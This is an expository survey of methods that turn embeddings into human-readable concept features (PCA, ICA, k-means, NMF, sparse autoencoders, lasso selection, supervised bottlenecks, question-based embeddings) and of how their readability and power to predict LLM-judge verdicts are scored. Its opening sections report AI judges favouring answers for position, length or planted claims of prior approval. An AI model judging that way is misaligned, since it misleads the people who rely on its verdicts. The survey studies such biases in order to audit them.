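# Comparing methods that extract human-readable concepts from embeddings: interpretability and power to predict model decisions

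## Embeddings, concepts and the decisions to be explained

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an input, such as a sentence, a document or an image. Networks learn embeddings from data, and inputs with similar content tend to get similar embeddings, which makes them useful for search, sorting and prediction. A program can compare two embeddings to detect that two texts are similar, but people cannot tell from the raw numbers what the texts have in common. Researchers have therefore built extraction methods, which turn embeddings into a fixed number of features, each meant to have a short description in plain language. Studies compare these methods on how readable the features are and how well they predict a model's decisions.

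In much of this literature, the decision to be explained is a verdict on a piece of writing. A language model acts as a judge when someone gives it a question with one or more answers and asks for a score or a preference. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a scoring judge as a function from a prompt containing the question and answer to a number between 1 and 10. A pairwise judge reads answers A and B and names the better one. Developers use these verdicts to rank models and produce training data because human ratings are costly. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) credits the foundational work to Zheng and colleagues, who in 2023 asked people and language models which of two AI-generated answers they preferred and found substantial agreement.

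Even when there is agreement on most cases, judges may decide the rest for bad reasons. Judges favour answers because of their position in the prompt or their length. Xu and colleagues changed scores without changing the answer, by adding a note that most earlier reviewers had liked it or a label attributing it to a stronger model. Researchers mostly found such biases by testing for ones they already suspected. Concept extraction is attractive because it might reveal biases nobody thought to test for.

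### Why single coordinates have no readable meaning

Arnaudo and colleagues give the example of an instructor who has last year's essays and their grades. She could train a model to predict grades from the essays' embeddings and use it to grade this year's essays, but it would not give her a rubric. Trying to recover one by working out what each coordinate of the embeddings stands for rarely works, partly for a geometrical reason.

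Suppose an embedding had two coordinates, and the first happened to rise with how firmly a text refuses a request and the second with the text's length. If we rotate the embeddings by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are (refusal + length)/√2 and (length − refusal)/√2, and neither has a sensible name. The rotation preserves every distance and angle between texts. A linear classifier also loses nothing, because its weights can rotate with the embedding. If $u$ is the embedding, $w$ the weights and $Q$ any rotation, then $(uQ)(Q^\top w) = uw$. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves this for models that learn embeddings together with a prediction layer, and concludes that interpretation should not rest on coordinate values. Training that rewards only good predictions doesn't favor the readable axes over any others. Statisticians met the same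 problem long ago in factor analysis, as *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) recounts, and dealt with it by choosing, among rotations that fit equally well, one with a simple structure.

The rotation argument does not hold for layers that apply a function to each coordinate separately, because rotating the coordinates there would change the result. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such coordinates a "privileged basis" and reserves the word "neuron" for them. The separate functions encourage each neuron to line up with a single property, but neurons often don't. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores a vast number of concepts by spreading each over a combination of neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. They cite an early attempt, from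 2023, to have GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 neurons got a description from which a second model could predict the neuron's activity with a score of 0.8 or more. Some of the low scores may be due to GPT-4 rather than the neurons. Still, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that descriptions fit much better when the features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds an embedding from a few active features out of a larger set.

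So the embedding does contain the information, but along directions that don't align with any single coordinate. In the classic example, subtracting the embedding of "woman" from that of "man" gives a direction for gender.

### What a concept feature is

Peng and colleagues distinguish features from concepts. A feature is a number, while a concept is a characteristic that an input may or may not have and that someone can state in ordinary language. Here, a concept feature is one output of an extraction method, a number for each input that should track one describable property. The method guarantees only the number, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether it tracks such a property.

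Suppose a judge has to pick between two answers to a user who asked how to open a locked door without the key. Answer A declines to help, and answer B explains what to do. A feature's activation is its value on an input. For a feature described as "refuses the request instead of answering", the activation on this pair might be +2. It would be about −2 if the answers were swapped, and near zero if both answers helped. If the judge tends to reject A when the activation is high, over thousands of pairs, the feature helps predict the verdict. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) compared five extraction methods on the preferences of three judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, and found several features about refusal.

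### Whose embedding it is

Nothing so far has fixed which network supplies the embedding. Studies differ on this, and the difference changes what their results mean.

The judges in Wedgwood and colleagues' study are GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The embeddings come from a separate encoder, which is an embedding model other than the model whose decisions are under study. This encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, turns a text into 1,536 numbers that the judges never see. The features therefore describe the texts that the judge read, and any link to the verdict is a statistical link between properties of texts and choices. We can use these links to study what kinds of answer a judge favours, and whether people or other judges favour them as much. This approach also works on closed commercial models, because it needs only texts and verdicts.

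Even if a refusal feature extracted from the answers' embeddings predicts a judge's verdicts, this does not show that the judge represents refusal in any form, or that refusal itself changed the verdicts. The cause could be something that accompanies refusal, such as length, since refusals tend to be short. These features also miss anything the encoder leaves out. For example, they cannot capture a judge's habit of choosing whichever answer comes second, because an answer's position is not a property of its text.

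The alternative is to use an internal representation, an embedding taken from inside the model whose decisions are under study. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier $f$ into two parts, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. The part $h$ turns the input into an internal representation, and $g$ turns that representation into the output. An extraction method $t$ maps the representation to concept features, and an exact or approximate inverse $t^{-1}$ rebuilds the representation from them. A researcher can then run $g(t^{-1}(t(h(x))))$ to check whether the model makes the same decision using only the information in the features. This test isn't possible with a separate encoder, because no part of GPT-5.1 accepts vectors from text-embedding-3-small. The researcher has to fit a new predictor instead, and its success is evidence of how the texts relate to the verdicts, but not of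 how the judge reached them.

Access to a model's internal representations also allows experiments. Xu and colleagues found directions in the representations of three open models along which biased inputs differ from clean ones. Adding such a direction to a clean input's representation produced biased scores, and subtracting it from that of a biased input moved the scores back towards normal. Random directions of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. The study tested seven judges in all, but for a closed model such as GPT-4.1 the researchers could only vary the input and observe the score.

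Finding information in a judge's internal representation does not, however, show that the judge used it. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims: that information can be decoded from the representation, that changing the representation changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information when it decided. They establish the first two and leave the third open. On a benchmark where the answer that looks better is deliberately the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. A small classifier they trained on the same judges' internal representations reached 84.6%, and still reached 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and eight other surface properties, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels. The representations therefore contained information about which answer people preferred,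 but the verdicts went against that preference more often than not. A feature extracted from such a representation could be readable and accurate about the answers, yet have little to do with the decision.

The two settings differ in whose decisions are being explained, regardless of whether the embeddings come from the middle or the end of a network. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass texts through Llama 3.3 70B, extract features from its fiftieth layer and use them to compare Grok 4's answers with those of nine other models. Although the vectors are internal to Llama, Llama is a separate encoder when the question is about Grok.

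### Why one score is not enough

A feature can be readable without helping to predict a decision. Peng and colleagues list features from a collection of congressional speeches, including "North Dakota or its communities" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn". Anyone could check whether a text matches these, but they seem unlikely to help predict which of two chatbot answers a judge will pick.

A feature can also predict decisions well without explaining them. One example is the score of a linear classifier trained to predict the judge's verdicts from the embeddings. Used as a single feature, this score predicts the verdicts exactly as well as the whole classifier. But it is a weighted sum of every coordinate, and its best short description is "answers this judge prefers", which does not explain the verdicts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) makes the same criticism of reward models, which learn from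 human preferences to give each answer a single number, because these numbers rank the answers without showing which properties determined the ranking.

Actual extraction methods fall between these extremes, and doing well on one score doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. The methods that predicted best in Wedgwood and colleagues' comparison gave few readable features. How much that matters depends on how the features will be used.

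An auditor looking for unsuspected biases needs readability above all, because an unreadable feature gives them nothing to test. Peng and colleagues point out that once a concept is in words, the auditor can test it without the feature that suggested it, by labeling the texts for the property directly and comparing the labels with the verdicts. A feature that is only a middling predictor, or that misses some of the texts it should catch, can therefore still lead the auditor to a real bias.

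By contrast, descriptions aren't needed to forecast decisions, for example to flag doubtful verdicts for human review. Xu and colleagues used their bias directions to predict when a judge's score would drop unfairly, which does not depend on knowing what the directions stand for. On three held-out benchmarks, their predictor reached an AUC of 0.82, against about 0.63 for one that used the text. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance.)

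Explaining a single decision is the most demanding of these uses. To explain why the judge rejected answer A in the locked-door case, a feature must be active on that pair, its description must be true of the pair, and it must have pushed the output towards rejection. For internal features, Poché and colleagues estimate this push by multiplying the feature's activation by the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature. In a linear classifier, this is the weight times the activation, so a feature that predicts well on average contributes nothing to a case where it is inactive. The same product can be computed with a separate encoder, but it explains the fitted classifier's prediction rather than the judge's verdict.

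### The stages of a comparison

Published comparisons differ in detail but mostly go through the same steps.

1. **Embed.** The researchers collect inputs together with the model's decisions on them, and obtain an embedding of each input. For pairs of answers they often subtract one answer's embedding from the other's, so that the numbers represent how the two differ. For internal representations they run the model and record its vectors. Xu and colleagues do this at every layer, for the last token (word or word-piece) of the prompt.

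2. **Extract.** Each method turns the embeddings into concept features. The candidates range from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, to sparse autoencoders. Wedgwood and colleagues fix the number at 32 features for every method, which stops a method from winning simply by having more of them.

3. **Describe.** A language model reads inputs on which a feature is strongly active and proposes a phrase for what they share. Wedgwood and colleagues show it the five pairs with the largest activations; the labels that Jiang and colleagues use come from ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not. Feldhus and Kopf warn that the phrase depends heavily on the prompt and on which model writes it, and that it often comes out too broad.

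4. **Check the descriptions.** Another language model gets the phrase and a set of fresh inputs, without the activations, and marks where the property appears. If the marks match the activations, the description passes. The number of features that pass can serve as the interpretability score.

5. **Predict the decisions.** The researchers fit a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, from the activations to the model's decisions on one part of the data, and score its predictions on the rest.

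6. **Compare.** Every method now has a score for readability and a score for prediction on the same inputs and the same decisions.

Step 4 tests the phrase, while step 5 uses only the activations and would give the same result if every phrase were wrong. Suppose the refusal feature is also somewhat active on curt answers that do not refuse. The description may well pass its check, and the activations may predict the verdicts, but part of that prediction could come from curtness, and neither step tests whether refusal itself predicts the verdicts. Labelling the texts directly for refusal, as Peng and colleagues suggest, would test this. Poché and colleagues instead show a language model the explanations along with examples of the classifier's decisions, and count how often it correctly predicts the classifier's decisions on new inputs.

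## How concept features are extracted from embeddings

Most extraction methods have two parts. An encoder $E$ maps an embedding $z$ with $d$ coordinates to $m$ activations $a_1, \dots, a_m$, one for each concept feature. (It belongs to the extraction method, unlike the separate encoder, which produced $z$ in the first place.) A decoder $D$ then rebuilds the embedding from the activations. The decoder is usually linear, which means that each feature has a direction $v_j$ with $d$ coordinates, and the rebuilt embedding is

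$$\hat z = b + a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_m v_m ,$$

where $b$ is a constant, often the average embedding. If the refusal feature has an activation of 2 on some text, the decoder adds the refusal direction twice. Nobody needs the decoder to describe the features or to predict verdicts from them. Its use is in the fitting, because features that can rebuild the embedding must have kept most of its information.

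Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several methods for explaining image classifiers solve the same problem, known as dictionary learning. Stack $n$ embeddings as the rows of a matrix $Z$, their activations as the rows of $U$, and the directions as the columns of $V$. Leaving out the constant, each method minimises

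$$\lVert Z - UV^\top \rVert_F^2 ,$$

which is the squared error summed over every coordinate of every embedding. The methods differ in what they require of $U$ and $V$:

| Method | Activations | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | any values | perpendicular, length 1 |
| k-means | one is 1, the rest are 0 | any |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | zero or positive | no negative coordinates |
| Sparse autoencoder | computed by a network, at most $K$ of them nonzero | any |

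These requirements largely determine which features are extracted. For any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $U$ with $UR$ and $V^\top$ with $R^{-1}V^\top$ leaves the product unchanged, so the error alone cannot determine the features. This is the same rotation problem that raw embeddings have, and each row of the table gives a different way to resolve it.

The same form works for embeddings from a separate encoder and for internal representations. For internal representations, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) proves that a small reconstruction error keeps the model's output close to the original, as long as the output does not change too sharply with the representation.

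A toy example with two-dimensional embeddings illustrates what each requirement does. Suppose every text is exactly one of three equally common kinds. Refusals have the embedding $(1, 0)$, jokes have $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and texts that cite a law have $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. These points are the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Ideally, a method would return three features, each active on one kind of text.

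### PCA and ICA

PCA finds perpendicular directions one at a time, each capturing as much of the remaining variance as possible. A feature's activation is the embedding's coordinate along that feature's direction. For a given number of features, no other linear decoder reconstructs the data with a smaller squared error (the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem). But the activations can be positive or negative and are rarely zero, so nearly every feature is active to some extent on every text.

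In the toy example, the embeddings average to zero and their second-moment matrix, the average of $zz^\top$, is

$$\frac13\begin{pmatrix} 1+\frac14+\frac14 & 0-\frac{\sqrt3}{4}+\frac{\sqrt3}{4} \\ 0-\frac{\sqrt3}{4}+\frac{\sqrt3}{4} & 0+\frac34+\frac34 \end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance is therefore ½ in every direction, so PCA has no preferred axes, and any perpendicular pair rebuilds the data perfectly. If the software happens to return the original axes, the first component is 1 on refusals and −½ on everything else, which makes it a usable refusal feature, while the second contrasts jokes with laws. If it returns axes rotated by 15 degrees, the first component is 0.97 on refusals, −0.26 on jokes and −0.71 on laws, and the second is −0.26, 0.97 and −0.71. Both are hard to describe in a phrase. No rotation can make a component active on only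 one kind of text, because the three embeddings sum to zero and so their activations on any axis do too.

In real data, two PCA axes rarely capture exactly the same variance, but they often capture nearly the same amount, which makes the axes depend on which texts are in the sample. Fel and colleagues found PCA's directions much less stable across subsets of the data than those of k-means or non-negative matrix factorisation. They also point out that PCA misses anything that doesn't vary. If every image in a collection shows a dog's head, the head contributes no variance, so PCA misses it even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

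Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses axes by trying to make the activations statistically independent, so that one activation carries no information about the others. This is a stricter requirement than PCA's, which only makes them uncorrelated. The usual algorithm first rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, as the toy data already do, and then rotates the axes until the distribution of each activation is as far as possible from a bell curve. Mixtures of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so an axis far from one probably carries a single quantity. A property that is absent from most texts and strong in a few has a distribution far from a bell curve, so ICA can find readable axes that PCA would blend.

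However, ICA in this form returns at most as many features as the embedding has coordinates, so in the toy example it can return only two features for three properties. ICA also assumes that the features are independent, but these properties are not, since each excludes the others. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) includes ICA among its baselines for embeddings of satellite images, partly to test whether readable features can be found by changing the axes or require a larger and sparser set of directions.

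### k-means and non-negative matrix factorisation

k-means sorts the embeddings into $m$ clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of $m$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until nothing changes. Each direction $v_j$ is a centre, and the only active feature on a text is the one for its cluster. ACE, an early method for image classifiers, extracted concepts in this way from segments of images.

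On the toy data, k-means can find the three corners, which are exactly the right features. It fails when a text has more than one property. Suppose a text refuses with a joke, and its embedding is the sum of the two, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. This point is equally far from the refusal centre and the joke centre, so k-means assigns it to one and loses the other property. Extra clusters could cover the combinations, but ten properties that combine freely would need 1,024 clusters. k-means features therefore tend to resemble topics or types of text. Fel and colleagues stress that k-means has the advantage of always rebuilding an embedding as a cluster centre, which stays close to real data. PCA can rebuild vectors that the network could never produce.

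Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows several features to be active at once, but they can only be added together. Because one direction cannot cancel what another contributes, the features tend to be parts of things, such as a wheel or an ear, whereas a PCA component usually involves the whole image. Many activations are zero, though fewer than with k-means. Kůr and colleagues describe ICE, a method that applies NMF to a network's representation of each location in an image, so that each feature gives a map of where its concept appears. ICE has no formula for encoding a new image, so it keeps the directions fixed and searches numerically for the non-negative activations that best reconstruct the image's representation.

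NMF needs embeddings without negative coordinates. Image networks often produce these because many of their layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Text embeddings generally have negative coordinates, as does the toy example. The natural compromise is to keep the activations non-negative but allow the directions to have negative coordinates.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder makes that compromise and adds a limit on how many features are active at once. Its encoder is a single layer of a neural network:

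$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wz + c).$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$, the offsets $c$ and the decoder's directions together until the rebuilt embeddings are close to the originals.

For the toy data, we can use the three embeddings as both the rows of $W$ and the decoder's directions, and set the offsets to zero. A refusal then gives $Wz = (1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, which the ReLU turns into $(1, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns exactly the refusal embedding. Jokes give $(0,1,0)$ and laws give $(0,0,1)$. This ideal result needs three directions in a two-dimensional space, where at most two can be perpendicular. Real SAEs often have many more features than the embeddings have coordinates. For example, Benson and colleagues' reference models use 1,024 features for embeddings with as few as 64 coordinates.

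Both requirements on the activations are necessary here. Since the three directions sum to zero, the activations $(2, 1, 1)$ also rebuild a refusal perfectly, and only sparsity rules them out. Non-negativity matters for the refusal with a joke. Its embedding happens to be exactly minus the law embedding, so with signed activations the sparsest code would be −1 on the law feature, which is a poor account of a text that merely jokes and refuses. With non-negative activations the sparsest code is $(1, 1, 0)$. (The simple encoder above would activate the right two features, at half that strength.)

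The training objective does not refer to meaning. Researchers expect readable features because any one text involves only a few of the concepts people have words for, so limiting the number of active features should favor using one feature per concept. This often works, but not always. Benson and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which several features each cover part of one broader class; an SAE might have separate features for medical and legal refusals and none for refusal in general. Some features also go "dead", meaning they stop being active on any input, and many SAEs are trained with an extra loss term to counter this.

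SAEs enforce sparsity in different ways. In the older version, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, training minimises

$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,(|a_1| + \dots + |a_m|),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of activation. The drawback is that correct activations pay it too. If the refusal feature has activation $a$ on a toy refusal, the loss is $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the activation is 0.9 when it should be 1. The network could also dodge the price by making activations tiny and directions long, so Benson and colleagues reset every direction to length 1 before each training step. And since $\lambda$ does not directly fix how many features are active, they had to tune it to reach the number they wanted.

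A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the $K$ largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero. Training then minimises only the rebuilding error, so the remaining activations do not shrink. However, every text gets the same number of active features, and a one-line reply presumably needs fewer than a long essay. BatchTopK lets this number vary by keeping the $B \times K$ largest activations across a training batch of $B$ texts, so that a text has $K$ active features on average. After training, it uses a fixed threshold instead, so a text's activations no longer depend on which other texts are in the batch.

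The Matryoshka variant, named after the nested dolls, is designed to learn concepts at different levels of detail. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) train such SAEs with 32 features on people's choices between answers, using the loss $L_8 + L_{32}$. Here $L_{32}$ is the error in reconstructing the embedding from all 32 features, and $L_8$ is the error when using only the first eight. Because the first eight must also reconstruct the embedding without the others, training pushes them towards broad concepts, while the other 24 can add finer ones.

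### Extraction from the difference between two answers

When the data are choices between two answers, A and B, Movva and colleagues train their SAEs on the difference between the answers' embeddings, $z_A - z_B$. Subtracting largely removes what the answers share, such as the topic of the question.

Representing differences between embeddings requires signed activations. In the toy example, if answer A is a refusal and answer B contains a joke, the ideal activations are $(1, -1, 0)$, where the minus sign shows that B contains more joking. A ReLU would turn the −1 into zero, which could then mean either that neither answer contains a joke or that B contains more joking. Movva and colleagues found that SAEs with a ReLU compensated by learning each concept twice, once for A and once for B. When they removed the ReLU, a single feature covered both cases. Signed activations bring back the ambiguity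 of the toy example, where the opposite of one concept was indistinguishable from the sum of two others, but this should be less of a problem when there are many more coordinates than features.

They also use only 32 features, with about four active per pair, whereas SAEs trained on a language model's internal representations may have tens of thousands. Their reason is that two answers to the same question differ in a limited number of ways. Going from 32 features to 128 produced more distinct concepts overall, but a larger share were duplicates or hard to describe, and predictions of people's choices did not improve. They chose these settings partly by counting how many features got a description that passed its check. That is sensible, but Wedgwood and colleagues adopted the same settings and then used a similar count to compare SAEs with PCA, which has no such settings to tune, so their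 comparison may favor SAEs.

Taking differences removes whatever the two answers share. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the difference contains nothing about formality, even if formality matters a great deal to the judge. Movva and colleagues call the properties that vary within pairs "measurable preferences", and those that also predict the choice "expressed preferences". The difference also leaves out the question, but adding the question's embedding did not consistently improve their predictions, perhaps because an answer usually reveals what the user asked.

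Wedgwood and colleagues apply both PCA and an SAE to these differences, and call the methods differential PCA and differential SAE. Movva and colleagues had trained a separate SAE on each dataset to learn its particular features. Wedgwood and colleagues instead train one SAE on three datasets combined, reasoning that the same AI judge can decide every pair.

### Selecting features with the lasso

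None of the methods so far uses the verdicts, so some of the 32 features allowed will capture large differences that the judge ignores. One remedy is to extract more features than needed and keep those that predict the verdict.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, do this with the lasso, a regression that sets many of its weights to exactly zero. With the verdicts in a vector $y$, the activations of $N$ texts in a matrix $A$ and one weight per feature in $\beta$, it minimises

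$$\frac1N \lVert y - A\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert \beta \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. (For yes/no outcomes a logistic loss replaces the squared error.) When the features are uncorrelated and have the same scale, the solution is simple. Each weight is the feature's covariance with the verdict, moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and a feature whose covariance is smaller than that gets no weight at all. Raising $\lambda$ removes more features. Real features are often correlated, and then the lasso may keep one and drop another that predicts almost as well, so a dropped feature is not necessarily irrelevant to the judge.

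Researchers can save money by discarding the unpredictive features first and paying for descriptions only of the rest. A trained SAE computes all the activations of a text in one pass, whereas checking descriptions takes a language model call for each description on each text. Peng and colleagues report that skipping the SAE and selecting coordinates of the raw embedding gives worse hypotheses.

In Wedgwood and colleagues' version, an SAE learns one set of 128 features from the differences, and for each judge the lasso keeps the 32 that best predict that judge's verdicts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) notes that any statistical model can select the features, including one that accounts for variables the researcher already knows about. If length is one of these variables, a feature is selected only if it helps predict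 the verdict beyond what length predicts.

### Training a narrow layer on the decisions

The lasso can only select from existing features, whereas supervised extraction uses the verdicts while learning the features. Its architecture comes from the concept bottleneck model, a type of classifier that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. As Kůr and colleagues describe the design, the user names the concepts, and each training input is labeled with the concepts it has. The first part of the network learns to predict the concepts, and the second part predicts the class from those predictions alone. The concept predictions form a narrow layer whose coordinates are named from the start, although their values can also carry information beyond the named concepts.

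Wedgwood and colleagues keep the narrow layer but have no concept labels. Their network scores one answer at a time:

1. It receives the embedding $p$ of the prompt and the embedding $r$ of the answer, together with their coordinate-by-coordinate product and the absolute differences $|p - r|$. This makes 6,144 numbers.
2. Two hidden layers reduce these to 512 and then 128 numbers.
3. A linear "concept layer" reduces them to 32.
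4. A weighted sum of the 32 numbers gives the answer's score $s$.

For a pair of answers, the difference $s_1 - s_0$ determines the predicted probability that the judge prefers answer 1, and training fits these probabilities to the verdicts. The researchers then apply PCA to the concept layer ("supervised PCA") or train a 32-feature SAE on it ("supervised SAE").

Training doesn't ensure that the "concept layer" contains separate concepts. The score is a weighted sum of the layer's values, so only changes along one direction in the layer affect it. The network can therefore predict verdicts well without learning 32 separate concepts, or even two. Applying PCA afterwards doesn't help much, because keeping all 32 components of a 32-dimensional layer only rotates it, and there is no particular reason for the new axes to be readable. An SAE at least favours sparse features, but it can only find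 concepts that the layer has kept.

Supervised methods also have advantages besides access to the verdicts. The network receives the prompt as input, and its hidden layers can combine properties, for instance by scoring refusal higher when a request is dangerous and lower when it is harmless. A linear classifier on features of the answers' difference doesn't receive the prompt and can't combine properties this way. If a supervised method predicts better than differential PCA, part of the gain may therefore come from its inputs and hidden layers.

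### Starting from words

Other methods start with a description and compute the numbers from it. An early example is the concept activation vector, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image networks. A user collects examples that show a concept and others that don't, then fits a linear classifier to the network's internal representations of them. The classifier's weights give a direction for the concept. The method is limited to concepts that the user thinks of and can find examples for.

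Language models have made question-based embeddings cheaper to produce. Each coordinate in these embeddings is the answer to a yes/no question about the text, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The question itself, such as "Does the text refuse a request?", describes the coordinate. To study how a judge chooses between answers A and B, a researcher could subtract B's coordinates from A's. For this question, +1 would mean that only A refuses.

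Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, build on a method that writes the questions automatically. It clusters a large collection of texts by their ordinary embeddings. For each cluster, a language model is given some texts from inside the cluster and some from outside, and writes ten questions whose answer should be yes for the texts inside and no for those outside. The method then checks the questions on further texts and removes any that are near-duplicates.

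Asking a language model every question about every text would be expensive, so it answers each question for only 100 texts. A small regression model learns from these answers to predict the rest from each text's ordinary embedding. This weakens the claim that such features are readable by construction, because anyone can read the question, but the coordinate is a prediction from an opaque embedding and can be wrong. Oda and colleagues warn that a low threshold for counting a prediction as a yes may produce yeses that a human reader would reject.

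Using more questions makes the embeddings better at tasks such as search, but gives people more to read. Oda and colleagues arrange their questions in levels from general to specific, with 861 at the second level and 13,914 at the fourth. Going from the third level to the fourth improved performance only slightly and added a lot of reading. To reduce the reading, they show people general questions in place of the specific ones that imply them.

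Question-based embeddings have no decoder, so there is no reconstruction error to show what the questions missed. If a judge favours answers that end with an offer of further help, and no question covers endings, the features may not show this preference. For paired choices, Inverse Constitutional AI lowers this risk by having a language model read the pairs and propose principles that might explain the choices. The method then groups and tests these principles. The proposals still depend on the patterns the language model detects in a few pairs at a time, whereas an SAE learns from all the pairs at once.

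## How interpretability is scored

Unless an extraction method starts from words, someone has to describe its features and check whether the descriptions fit. Most studies measure description fidelity, which is how well a reader can tell from the description alone which inputs activate the feature. Checking 32 features on 300 pairs of answers each takes 9,600 readings per method, so researchers mostly use language models as the readers.

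### Writing a description and checking it

Wedgwood and colleagues follow a typical procedure. They use GPT-5.1 to describe each feature, in terms of answer A, from the five pairs of answers with the largest activations in absolute value.

A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then applies the description to 100 other pairs. It replies "A", "B" or "Neither", depending on which answer shows the property more strongly, with instructions to choose A or B whenever it can. If the description fits, GPT-5 mini should mostly pick A where the activation is positive and B where it is negative.

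A permutation test checks whether the replies match the activations better than expected by chance. It shuffles the activations among the pairs many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that match the replies at least as well as the real activations do. A feature counts as interpretable if its p-value is below 5% divided by the number of features tested (a Bonferroni correction).

The method comes from Bills and colleagues, who tried to describe GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023. Their second model, the simulator, predicted the neuron's activation on every token of a text, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Paulo and colleagues later introduced two tests that need less computation. In detection, the model only predicts whether the described property occurs anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked,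 and the model predicts whether they are examples of the property. An embedding of a whole text gives each feature one activation per text rather than one per token, so studies that use a separate encoder check descriptions with a form of detection.

The inputs that activate a feature most strongly are not always the best examples for describing it. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) had language models describe features of face, tissue and satellite images from differently chosen examples. They scored each description by F1, which combines precision (the share of images judged to match the description that activate the feature) with recall (the share of activating images judged to match). On tissue slides, descriptions written from the most strongly activating images scored 63.6%. Drawing the examples at random from the upper 60% of activating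 images raised this to 69.9%. One feature for pale staining was most active on empty slides, which are pale but are poor examples of a staining problem. Computer-generated faces have few such outliers, and the most strongly activating images worked almost as well for them as any other choice.

A feature can therefore fail its check because the examples were badly chosen or because the second model misreads the inputs. Movva and colleagues note that a high score requires a readable feature, a good description and a reliable checker, so readers cannot tell from a low score which of these was missing. To score each feature fairly, they generate five candidate descriptions, each from five examples drawn at random from the top 5% of the feature's activations, and keep the description that scores best.

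### How little a pass demands

The two common ways to turn these results into one number per method are to count the features that pass the significance test, as Wedgwood and colleagues do, and to average a graded score over all the features. Movva and colleagues report both numbers. They code the replies as +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither, and define fidelity as the correlation $r$ between these codes and the activations.

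A pass only shows that the match is unlikely to be pure luck. For a correlation measured on $n$ inputs, the usual test statistic is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+n-2}} .$$

With 32 features, the Bonferroni correction lowers the 5% level to 0.05/32, or about 0.16%. At that level $t$ has to exceed 3.25 for 100 inputs and 3.19 for 300. The smallest correlation that passes is then

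$$\frac{3.25}{\sqrt{3.25^2+98}} \approx 0.31 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{3.19}{\sqrt{3.19^2+298}} \approx 0.18 .$$

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that one quantity accounts for in the other. A passing description may thus account for as little as 10% of the variance in the activations with 100 inputs, and 3% with 300. (A permutation test gives roughly the same thresholds if it uses the correlation as its measure of association.)

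Suppose half the activations are positive and half negative, all of about the same size, and the second model always picks A or B. If it is right on a share $p$ of the pairs, the correlation is $2p-1$. A correlation of 0.31 then means 66 correct replies out of 100, compared with 50 from guessing. With 300 pairs, 59% correct is enough.

The two summaries can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose one method returns 32 features with a measured correlation of 0.35 each, and another returns 16 with 0.9 and 16 with 0.2. On 100 inputs, all 32 of the first method's features pass but only 16 of the second's, although the second method has the higher average correlation (0.55 against 0.35) and is surely more useful to someone who wants to read the features. On 300 inputs, the weak features would pass too, and the counts would be equal. Counts are therefore not comparable between studies with different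 numbers of test inputs, whereas an average correlation doesn't increase just from testing more inputs.

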